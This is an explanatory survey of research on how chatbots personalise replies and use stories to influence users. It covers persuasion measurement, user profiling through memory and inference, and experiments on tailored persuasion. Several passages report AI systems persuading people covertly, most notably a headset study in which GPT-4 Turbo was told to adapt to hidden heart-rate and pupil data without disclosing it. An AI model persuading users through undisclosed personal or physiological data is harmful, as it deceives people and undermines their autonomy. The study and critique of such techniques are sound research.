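# Personalisation and storytelling as means of influencing the users of AI systems

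## Personalisation, narrative and how influence is measured

Personalisation and storytelling are two ways a conversational AI system can influence its users. Personalisation means changing the system's output based on information it holds or has inferred about the individual user. A narrative, or story, is an account of connected events, true or invented, that happen to particular characters. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce text of their own. These models can write personalised arguments or new stories for millions of people at very little cost, and can combine the two.

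Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether she should sell her car and join a car-sharing club. In earlier chats, she has mentioned that she works nights, money is short and her car has just failed its inspection. If the chatbot's operator wants to promote the club, the reply could take any of four forms.

| | Untailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | A private car costs money even while it stands still: insurance, tax, repairs. Club members pay only for the hours they drive. | Your car needs repairs before it can pass its inspection, and money is short. The club would spare you that bill, and you could still book a car for your night shifts. |
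| Story | Tomas, a baker, sold his car after the third repair bill. He dreaded the winter. Then one icy morning he booked a club car from his kitchen and reached the bakery before the ovens were warm. | It is February and your shift ends at seven. You walk past the frozen cars outside the hospital to the one you booked on your break. No garage has rung you since autumn. |

A tailored message fits one recipient's traits, circumstances or stated views, while an untailored one would read the same for anyone who asked. In the bottom row, the reader follows events instead of weighing reasons. Stories may persuade partly through transportation, a reader's absorption in what happens. The difference between the columns is a matter of degree. If Tomas were a night nurse with a failing car, the story would still be about a stranger, but one chosen to resemble the user.

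### Terms and origins

Microtargeting means using data about narrow groups or individuals to choose or write political or commercial messages for them. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) treats it as another name for "personalized persuasion", but personalisation is broader and includes changes that aren't meant to persuade, such as a chatbot leaving meat out of a vegetarian's recipes.

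A persuasive message can be personalised in several ways, and an experiment on one gives little evidence about the others. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) takes its terms for these from Hawkins and colleagues. Contextualisation frames a message in surroundings the recipient knows, as when a chatbot explains insurance to a nurse with examples from a hospital ward. Content matching changes the substance by choosing an argument that addresses what is holding the recipient back. A message can also include the recipient's name or a statement that it was written for her.

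Definitions of persuasion differ on whether it must be intentional. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) follows a common usage in psychology and political science, which defines persuasion as communication intended to change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Yazan and colleagues count any change in attitude that results from exposure to a communication. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with language models, shows why the difference matters. Earlier research concentrated on models explicitly instructed to persuade, but a person who asks for ordinary advice has given no such instruction. The wider definition suits chatbots better because it does not require that anybody meant to change the user's mind. Whether influence is also manipulation depends on how it works, for instance whether it relies on deception.

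Chatbots come in two broad kinds. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers questions and carries out tasks on any subject. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, acts as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship. The same language model can power both, and many people confide in assistants. But with an assistant, one can usually identify a question, a reply and a decision, whereas a companion's user may come to value the relationship itself, which develops over many messages.

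Much of this vocabulary is older than chatbots. In the 1990s health researchers used computers to turn questionnaire answers into individual leaflets on smoking or diet, and advertisers later tried the same idea with richer data. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), Matz and colleagues were the first to test experimentally whether advertisements work better when they are written to suit the recipient's traits, such as low extraversion. Cambridge Analytica made the approach notorious. Hackenburg and Margetts recount in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) that the consultancy used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target political advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election. Recommender systems, which use past behaviour to predict what a person will want to watch or buy next, made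 personalisation an everyday experience. They choose among existing items, whereas a language model also writes the message. Before language models, the evidence on microtargeting was mixed, and by 2021 Teeny and colleagues were proposing that researchers ask when it works rather than whether it does.

### Rating, attitude and action

Saying that the chatbot persuaded the nurse could mean that she called its reply convincing, that her opinion of life without a car changed, whatever she thought of the reply, or that she sold the car.

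Researchers measure how persuasive a message seems by asking people to rate it, often from 1 to 7. They measure attitude change by asking the same opinion question before and after the message. In this literature, an attitude is a person's evaluation of an object, an idea or a policy, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) notes that it can change in direction, in strength or in both. To measure behaviour, researchers record a signature, a donation or a purchase. Studies have used all three measures, as well as stated intentions, to measure "persuasion". *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which had to pool these measures, warns that ratings may overestimate success because people give answers that look good or respond to a hypothetical situation.

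Ratings do carry some information. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 results, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. But if that correlation reflects differences between people, it is of little use for comparing messages. A driver who already wants to be rid of her car will probably find any argument for the club convincing. She will add to the correlation even though her attitude hasn't changed, and a designer cannot tell from her rating which of two arguments would change more minds.

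In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants argued with a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset. In half of the conversations, the headset passed the wearer's heart rate and pupil size to the model. Halfway through the session, the experimenter told participants about the sensing. Their ratings of persuasiveness were lower after that, but their opinions kept moving toward the chatbot's side about as much as before. The sample is tiny, and because the announcement always came at the midpoint, fatigue could equally have lowered the ratings.

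The reverse can also happen, with personalised appeals drawing more money despite being rated no more persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six charity appeals and let them share out a ten-cent bonus. In the second of two experiments, readers rated AI-written appeals tailored to their age, gender, politics and religiosity no more persuasive than generic ones (4.93 against 4.94 out of 7). Yet when human and AI-written appeals were combined, tailored appeals drew an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones.

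Disputes about tailoring are sometimes about which outcome to measure. Teeny and Matz criticised an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which tailoring had brought no gain. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that they had measured attitude change directly, which several of the studies on the other side had not.

Attitudes, in turn, are an uncertain guide to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. But how much a version of the chatbot moved opinions was only weakly related to how many signatures it collected, with a correlation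 of 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Filling the conversation with facts was among the best ways to shift opinion but the worst of the eight strategies at producing signatures. Part of the explanation may be that opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

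Correlations based on 15 and eight data points are imprecise, and the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signatures (from 16.2 to 23.7 points), which makes a correlation hard to detect. The result is a strong reason to measure behaviour directly, but weaker evidence that attitudes and behaviour are unrelated.

### How a persuasion experiment works

A hypothetical experiment on the car question shows the steps. Researchers ask 1,500 car owners how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that they would be better off without a car of their own. They then randomly assign the owners to three groups of 500. A chatbot gives one group the untailored argument and another the tailored argument. The third, the control group, chats with the same system about houseplants. Afterwards, everyone answers the question again.

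| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Effect against control | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houseplants (control) | 38 | 40 | – | – |
| Untailored argument | 38 | 48 | 8 points | 0.32 |
| Tailored argument | 38 | 49 | 9 points | 0.36 |

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to ask about. If the owners had picked their own chatbot, those already tired of their cars might have mostly chosen the same one. The control group shows what would have happened anyway. Its average rose by two points without any persuasion, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people reconsider. A before-and-after comparison alone would therefore have put the effect of the tailored argument at 11 points instead of 9.

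The persuasive effect is the difference between the average outcome of people who received a persuasive message and that of a control group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured it this way on British policy questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

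Researchers usually call these points on a 0 to 100 scale percentage points. An effect of 9 percentage points on an attitude scale may mean that everyone shifted a little, not that 9 people in 100 changed sides. For petition signing, it does mean that 9 more people in 100 signed, since each person either signs or does not. Relative increases can also be mistaken for percentage points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that telling a model to argue with information made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did, an increase from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

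The last column of the table divides each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the tailored argument has an effect of (49 − 40) / 25 = 0.36. This lets a reader compare a study that used a 100-point scale with one that used a 7-point scale. But the same 9 points would look larger in a group whose members already held similar opinions.

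A good experiment also includes a later follow-up with its participants. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. At that rate, the invented 9 points would shrink to between 3 and 4. Dropouts can also bias the results. If the people who quit are those whom a story annoys, the remaining participants will look more persuaded than the full group was. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, at slightly different rates across conditions. The main results held when the researchers reran the analysis as if none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

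### Isolating the effect of tailoring

In the invented experiment, receiving a tailored argument moved opinion by 9 points, but the tailoring itself accounted for only one of those points (49 − 48). Without the untailored group, the researchers could not have known this and could easily have announced that personalisation moves opinion by 9 points.

Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every participant received answers tailored to their political preferences. A later analysis found personalisation to be the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included people who received no personalised answers, and the groups did not differ significantly.

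The tailored and untailored messages have to come from the same system. If a new model writes one and a student writes the other, any difference in persuasiveness may reflect the quality of the writing. Using one model and fixed arguments still does not keep everything else equal. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the contextualised answers were about 21 words longer than the plain ones. Some researchers therefore add a group that receives messages tailored to the wrong person. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages tailored to each participant's real attributes, messages tailored to incorrect attributes and untailored messages, and compared all three with a control group. The untailored message is still needed when a study includes wrongly tailored ones. In the first experiment by Caffier and colleagues, correctly tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones,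 while appeals tailored to somebody else raised less. Without the generic appeals, the harm from wrong tailoring would have looked like a benefit of correct tailoring.

A one-point difference is also hard to detect. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, chance alone can easily push two averages three points apart. That is enough to explain the one-point difference, but well short of the 8- and 9-point differences from the control group. To have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference, the researchers would need roughly 10,000 people in each group, or fewer if they adjusted for each person's first answer. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants in their 2025 experiments, enough to estimate the average gain from personalisation at 0.43 points, plus or minus about 0.2.

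The same reasoning applies to stories. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 30 choices in writing persuasive messages, including whether to use a narrative. They left out a meta-analysis that had compared receiving a story with receiving no relevant message, because it could only show that a story persuades more than no message. Across 1,149 studies, the typical difference in persuasiveness between two forms of message was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, which is 5 points on the car scale. This small difference does not mean that the messages are weak, since two messages that both work well will also differ little.

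An experiment on tailored stories needs all four cells of the nurse's table, because the effects of two techniques may not add up. Yazan and colleagues tested contextualisation and a warm tone, separately and together, in a chatbot that argued against experts' advice on a flood-protection budget. Each feature alone made the chatbot about 7 points less effective, on a 100-point scale, at lowering confidence in the experts. With both features, the chatbot did about as well as the plain version. If the researchers had compared only the plain and combined versions, they would have found no clear difference and missed that each feature alone made the chatbot less effective.

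## How a chatbot builds a profile of its user and adapts to it

To write the nurse a tailored reply about her car, a chatbot needs the facts she mentioned in earlier chats. The language model does not retain these facts between conversations, so another part of the system has to store them and add them to the text the model receives. Everything the system has stored or inferred about her is her user profile.

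Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, separate memory from inference. Memory holds facts from a user's earlier messages, word for word or paraphrased, while inference adds conclusions the user never stated. Their example starts with a woman who wants help with a note to her manager. The last three rows below continue it with an invented request.

| Step | Content |
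|---|---|
| Message | She asks for help editing a sick-leave note. She has woken up with a fever again, but can send the client handoff tonight. |
| Stored facts | She has had a fever more than once. She offered to work while ill. |
| Inferred trait | She may feel pressure to work while sick (confidence 78%). |
| Later request | Help me plan next week. |
| Reply without the profile | Start with your hardest task on Monday morning, while you are fresh. |
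| Reply with the profile | Keep Monday light in case you are still recovering, and ask a colleague to cover the client call. |

The second reply is more considerate, if the inference is right. But an operator selling insurance against lost wages could use the same inference to open a sales pitch with her fear of missing work.

### What goes into a profile

Users provide some of the information directly. ChatGPT has a settings page for custom instructions, where people describe themselves and how they want it to answer. Other systems begin with a questionnaire or an interview. Past chats add much more, because people mention their jobs, families and health while asking about something else.

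Linked accounts give a chatbot information that the user never typed into it. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes asking Google's chatbot about tyres for the family minivan. Gemini suggested an all-weather set, citing road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Google Photos, and later read the van's licence plate from a picture. Personal Intelligence launched in January 2026 with links to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. According to Google, the photo data includes both the pictures and "insights derived from these". In November, Google also let users of AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, connect Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app (Stein, 2026, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*).

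A model can also infer traits from how and what a person writes. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a person who complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, mentions a crowded mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The person doesn't state a city or an age, but Industrial Area is a district of Doha, and someone who was at school in 2010 would now be about 28 to 33. Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier work that extends this kind of inference to the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion.

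Sensors are the least familiar source of information about a user. Headsets, watches and earbuds can measure a wearer's pulse during a conversation, giving the system data that changes from one reply to the next.

### How accurate the inferences are

The accuracy of a chatbot's profile varies widely by trait. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what chatbots could report about their users. Among facts, 93% of outputs about languages used and 86% of those about interests received one of the top two scores, compared with 58% for current residence. Among inferences, family composition had the lowest share, at 45%. The percentages seem to be based on very few outputs (the unrounded 45.45% equals 5 out of 11), so the order of the traits is more informative than the figures.

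*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) reports the largest test on real conversations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, listed lasting attributes of users from their chat histories, and human annotators judged whether the conversations supported each one. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real rather than synthetic, which suggests that tests on invented users overstate how well profiling works.

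In more than half of the doubtful attributes (54%), the model had turned a single event into a trait, such as recording one request for a translation as "is learning French". In another 16%, it had confused the task with the person, as when it credited the user with five years of marketing experience from a cover letter for a fictional applicant. The same error could affect political views. A pupil who asks for a speech against wind farms for a school debate could be recorded as an opponent of wind power. Many of these mistakes are easy to fix. When the researchers used a small model to flag unsupported attributes and sent them back for revision, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90% in a test on 250 attributes. But the annotators did not know the users and often disagreed with one another, and only the users could have said whether an attribute was true.

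*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot's estimates of its users' feelings with the users' own ratings. For 14 days, 19 people described everyday events to an emotional-support chatbot running on Claude Opus 4.8 and rated their feelings on scales from 1 to 9. The model estimated the same ratings from the text alone. Across 1,093 sessions, its estimates correlated with the users' ratings at 0.68 for how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, but at only 0.24 for arousal, meaning how calm or agitated they felt. One participant said the chatbot took her emotions to be "way too extreme".

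The accuracy of the chatbot's numerical estimates had little to do with how well participants felt it understood them. They never saw the estimates and instead judged the chatbot by its questions and acknowledgements. A user's sense of being understood is therefore poor evidence that the profile is correct.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it was a list of notes that the system mostly added to after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the method that has since replaced it. A background process combines many past conversations into an evolving summary, without the user having to ask. It also revises entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI introduced a first version in April 2025 and a much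 more capable one in 2026.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3% and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. These are large gains, but the 2026 version still failed to follow a user's preferences in more than a quarter of the test cases.

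According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary can leave out details that ChatGPT may still use. A list of sources may appear below a reply, though it may not show everything that shaped the reply. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a fact up but leaves the original chat in place, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it.

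Anthropic states that Claude's memory is on by default for individual users and carries context from earlier chats into new ones. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their past conversations. Topics that Anthropic classes as sensitive have a separate switch. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that this switch is off by default, and that once the user turns it on, a notice appears each time Claude saves information on a sensitive topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* states that even with the switch on, Claude does not store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

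Gemini's links to other Google apps are off by default. Google describes them as a beta feature not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In November 2026, Google added a page that sorts what Gemini remembers into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit or delete entries and see a history of changes (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, 2026).

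### From profile to reply

The simplest way to use a profile is to put a summary of it in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes. Along with the user's question, the model receives a passage that she does not see, such as "works night shifts; short of money; car failed inspection". Quan and colleagues limited this passage to 150 words. After each evening session, a second model rewrote it to include recurring themes, recent corrections and which advice had helped. Such a summary takes little computation and a person can read and edit it, but any information it omits cannot affect the reply.

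#### Retrieving relevant memories

Retrieval keeps the full record and searches it for each new question. Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but a user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*). When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on her next trip, Gemini therefore searches her email for the booking and past reservations, and passes only selected pieces to the model.

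Many systems search memories by similarity. They turn each memory and each question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and fetch the memories that most closely match the question. This misses relevant facts that don't resemble the question. For example, the nurse's night shifts have little in common with a question about car insurance, but they determine whether she can take the bus instead of driving.

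Zhang and colleagues tested several methods of selecting which of a user's attributes are relevant to a prompt. They compared the results with the judgement of three people, who considered about 20% of the attributes relevant. Similarity search matched their choices poorly. Language models did better, but they marked 40% to 60% of the attributes as relevant, and people disagreed with more than 60% of those selections. Before extra training, one small model selected "the user is creative" for a simple factual question, on the grounds that the answer could mention creative processes.

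For persuasion, the relevant memories are those that help predict which argument will change the user's mind. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park et al., 2026) describes a system for finding them. It uses data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes it. For each post, one model writes a search query about the person who posted it, such as whether she puts individual autonomy above collective benefit in healthcare. The system retrieves matching posts and comments from her history, a second model turns them into a short profile, and a third uses it to predict whether a comment will earn a delta. No one had labelled which profiles were good, so the researchers generated several for each post and trained the second model to prefer those that led to better predictions.

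With Llama-3.3-70B as the predictor, the F1 score rose from 33% without any user history to 47% with the profile. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model found. In the same experiment, the chance that the model ranked a successful comment above an unsuccessful one rose only from 65% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. With GPT-4o mini, this chance fell from 64% to 63%. A person's history therefore helps somewhat to predict what will persuade her, but most of the outcome remains unpredictable. With GPT-4o mini, generic profiles made by three older methods of summarising a user's history produced worse F1 scores than no profile at all.

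#### Fine-tuning on user data

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes its internal parameters. A model fine-tuned on one person's messages comes to reflect her tastes and phrasing, and needs no profile in the prompt. Park and colleagues describe this as effective but hard to scale, because the model needs retraining as new data arrive. It is also harder to correct than a written summary, from which a user can delete a line, because a fact such as her working nights is not stored in any single parameter.

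Building a profile of one user differs from the ordinary use of conversations to improve a model that everyone shares. OpenAI may train on personal users' chats and remembered information unless they switch this off. Venkatachary writes that Google trains Gemini on prompts, the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to answer them, and the replies, but not directly on a user's inbox.

#### Choosing among candidate replies

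A system can also write several replies and send only one. Call the conversation so far *h* and the user profile *u*. The language model samples *k* candidate replies, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ. A reward model, which is a model trained to score possible replies, then gives each one a score *r*(*h*, *u*, *y*), and the system sends the reply *y*\* with the highest score:

*y*\* = argmax *r*(*h*, *u*, *y*), for *y* in {*y*₁, …, *y*ₖ}

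Suppose the system writes three replies to the nurse. The one about repair bills scores 0.62, the one about air pollution scores 0.35, and the one about scraping ice off the windscreen after a night shift scores 0.71. The system sends her the highest-scoring reply, the one about ice. A retired user with a heated garage might get the reply about pollution, because the score depends partly on *u*.

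The score in the formula could measure accuracy, the user's approval or the chance of a sale, depending on how the developer trained the reward model. A predictor like the one by Park and colleagues could also supply the score, which would then be the probability of changing the user's mind.

The gain from picking the highest-scoring of several replies depends on how accurate the scorer is. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings of personalised replies, but the models' scores correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3. If scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, picking the best of four replies improves quality by an average of about 1.03 standard deviations with a perfect scorer, but only about 0.31 with a correlation of 0.3.

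When Zhang and colleagues used language models as judges, several open models gave higher scores to replies that explicitly mentioned a user's attributes, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", than to replies that didn't. Human raters scored the two kinds almost the same. A system that used one of those models to choose between replies would tend to send the ones that look personalised, whether or not their substance fits the user.

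### Hidden heart-rate and pupil data

In their headset experiment from November 2026, Wei and colleagues put the wearer's physical signals in the prompt and updated them at every turn. Each of the 24 participants chose four topics they had a clear opinion on, from a list that included AI ethics and the cost of living. GPT-4 Turbo then argued the opposite side aloud for six to eight minutes per topic, in replies of no more than two sentences.

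In the conversations with sensing, the model received figures for how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest turn, along with their resting averages. It was also instructed to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. In the other conversations, it received neither the data nor the instruction. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so nothing visible showed them which kind of conversation they were having.

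Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the experimenter told them about it, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, which could easily be chance.

Participants' opinions also shifted at least one point toward the chatbot's position, on a seven-point scale, in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%), compared with 12 of 46 without (26%). These counts combine conversations from before and after the announcement. On average, sensing increased the shift by 0.57 points, but the interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be close to zero.

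The sample was tiny, and all of it came through a university. Each person also discussed a different topic in each condition, and some topics may simply have been easier to argue. The biggest problem is that Wei and colleagues switched the data and the instruction on together. In a pilot test, they had separated the two and asked four researchers whether the replies adapted to the user's emotion:

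| What the model received | Judgements that found adaptation, out of 252 |
|---|---|
| Signals and instruction | 251 |
| Instruction only | 38 |
| Signals only | 7 |
| Neither | 18 |

In the pilot, heartbeat data alone had almost no effect, and the instruction gave the model little to act on without that data. But the pilot measured how replies looked, not whether they persuaded anyone. The main experiment had no group in which the model received the instruction with another person's heartbeat data, so it cannot show that the chatbot read its users correctly or that doing so mattered. With sensing on, 68% of replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without it, and conversations were slightly shorter. Another explanation, then, is that the chatbot may have seemed more persuasive because it asserted more and asked less, regardless of the user's pulse.

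### Where the process fails

Personal data often record an event without the reason for it. Woodward gives the example of a user whose photo library holds hundreds of pictures from a golf course. Gemini might infer that he loves golf, when he only goes there for his son. Venkatachary lists similar errors, such as inferring that a user likes heavy metal from a receipt for concert tickets that were a present for a brother. Even a correct inference can lead to poor answers if the model applies it everywhere. A coffee lover who asks for a trip to Australia may get an itinerary built around coffee shops, a problem that Google calls "tunnel vision".

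A profile can also go out of date after the system stores it. In an example from OpenAI, an older version of ChatGPT responds to a request for a late takeaway by suggesting restaurants in Singapore, long after the user has flown home. Other outdated memories are more painful. According to Venkatachary, Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. Corrections do not always help, since the model may still recommend a steakhouse a week after the user has said she doesn't usually eat steak.

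When a system knows little about a person, it may fall back on stereotypes. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, asked ChatGPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to build 800 websites, using requests that differed only in the customer's name and age. Although nobody had told the models to adapt, personal sites for older people more often included a photo gallery, men's sites used more blue, and online shops for women contained fewer files and less JavaScript, the code that makes a page interactive. In a second study, 20 people built websites with their own ChatGPT accounts. They mostly noticed personalisation in the text and seldom thought of the design or the code, so they would be unlikely to object to stereotypes there.

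Users can also object to inferences that are accurate. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Participants reacted with curiosity more often than distress, although people who volunteer their chat histories for a study are probably less private than most. Most participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference, either because it misrepresented them or because it was true and they did not want the system to have it.

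Mentioning a personal fact may also do very little to improve a reply. When Zhang and colleagues gave models only attributes that people had judged relevant, human raters still found 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than generic ones. The raters did not mark replies down for mentioning a personal fact outright, but the facts were about someone else, so the test could not detect how intrusive a reply would feel to the person it described.

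Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using inferences about them to improve its answers, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using those inferences. OpenAI has already introduced advertisements personalised to the conversation.

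## Do tailored arguments persuade more than untailored ones?

In most experiments that measured opinions, tailored messages persuaded people about as well as untailored ones from the same model. The largest experiment found that tailoring increased persuasion by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, and a more recent one found that it reduced persuasion by about seven points. Researchers have found clear benefits mainly when they asked people how persuasive a message seemed or compared a tailored chatbot with a human opponent.

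### Conflicting results in 2024

Some of the earliest experiments with ChatGPT matched advertisements to people's personalities. The model wrote iPhone advertisements for people at the high or low end of a Big Five trait. Participants said which they preferred and filled in a personality questionnaire. Extraverts tended to prefer the advertisement for extraverts, and people open to new experiences preferred the one written for them, but matching on agreeableness made no detectable difference. Of the 33 tests, which also covered exercise and climate policy, 30 favoured the matching message. In 20 of them the result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large.

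Most of these tests compared a message for one personality with a message for another, so part of the apparent benefit of tailoring may be that mismatched messages persuade less than untailored ones. Only the last experiment, with 297 people, included untailored advertisements. It asked people how much they would pay, but nobody actually paid for anything. On a slider that ran to $2,000, people who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For Nike trainers, the difference could easily have been chance.

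Real political advertisements gave a similar result. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, took ten that had run on Facebook in the UK and used a language model to score how well each would appeal to people high in openness. They asked 440 people, and later another 804, how persuasive the advertisements were. The match between an advertisement's score and the reader's openness helped to predict the rating, though these were again only ratings.

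Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions instead. Their experiment had 8,587 American participants, most of whom read a 200-word message that GPT-4 had just written on one of four political issues. For the tailored messages, the researchers gave the model between one and nine facts about the reader, drawn from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. They told it to use these facts to choose arguments, tone and style, but never to mention them. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion compared with the control group, in percentage points.

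| Issue | Tailored | Untailored | Tailored to the wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages were slightly less persuasive than the untailored ones, by 1.37 points. That gap could be due to chance, although the gaps on China and NATO were statistically significant. Messages tailored to the wrong facts had only half the effect of untailored ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Writing for a particular kind of person may therefore have made GPT-4's messages less persuasive, and using correct facts may have made up only part of the loss. Messages that drew on nine facts were no more persuasive than those that drew on one.

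Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on the audience. GPT-4's estimates of what particular groups believe may be wrong. Or its estimate of a group's average view may be accurate, but an argument written for the average Democrat, for example, can strike real Democrats as stereotyped.

### GPT-4 against human debaters

Critics of AI persuasion most readily quote a result from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 900 people to debate questions online, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended an assigned side for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political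 affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

Participants who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of moving closer to their opponent's side than participants who debated a human without that data (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An 81.2% increase raises odds of 1 to 1 to 1.81 to 1, which is a chance of 64.4%. This is why the experiment is also known for finding that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when it and a human were not equally persuasive. Human debaters with the same personal data did no better than those without it.

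But this comparison changes both the debater and the data. The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi and colleagues (2026) later found a calculation error, and their *Author Correction* of September 2026 changed the P value to 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%.

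That estimate is still large, and the correction does not prove that tailoring did nothing. With about 150 people facing each version of GPT-4, the experiment was too small to distinguish a big advantage from almost none. The 81.2% figure is nevertheless cited as evidence about tailoring. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, for instance, cites it to support the claim that conversational influence can be individualised.

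Salvi and colleagues analysed the wording of the transcripts and found that GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with personal data as without it. It is therefore unclear from the transcripts how the data would have helped. If tailoring did work, it was probably through the choice of arguments, which counts of pronouns and analytical words would not measure.

### Two experiments on immigration and schools

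In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues compared tailored and untailored messages directly. In May 2024, they ran one experiment with 1,862 Americans on immigration and another with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion. Some participants read a generic message and others read one tailored to details such as their religion, income, occupation and party. Two further groups had a six-turn conversation with the model, and the control groups read or chatted about board games.

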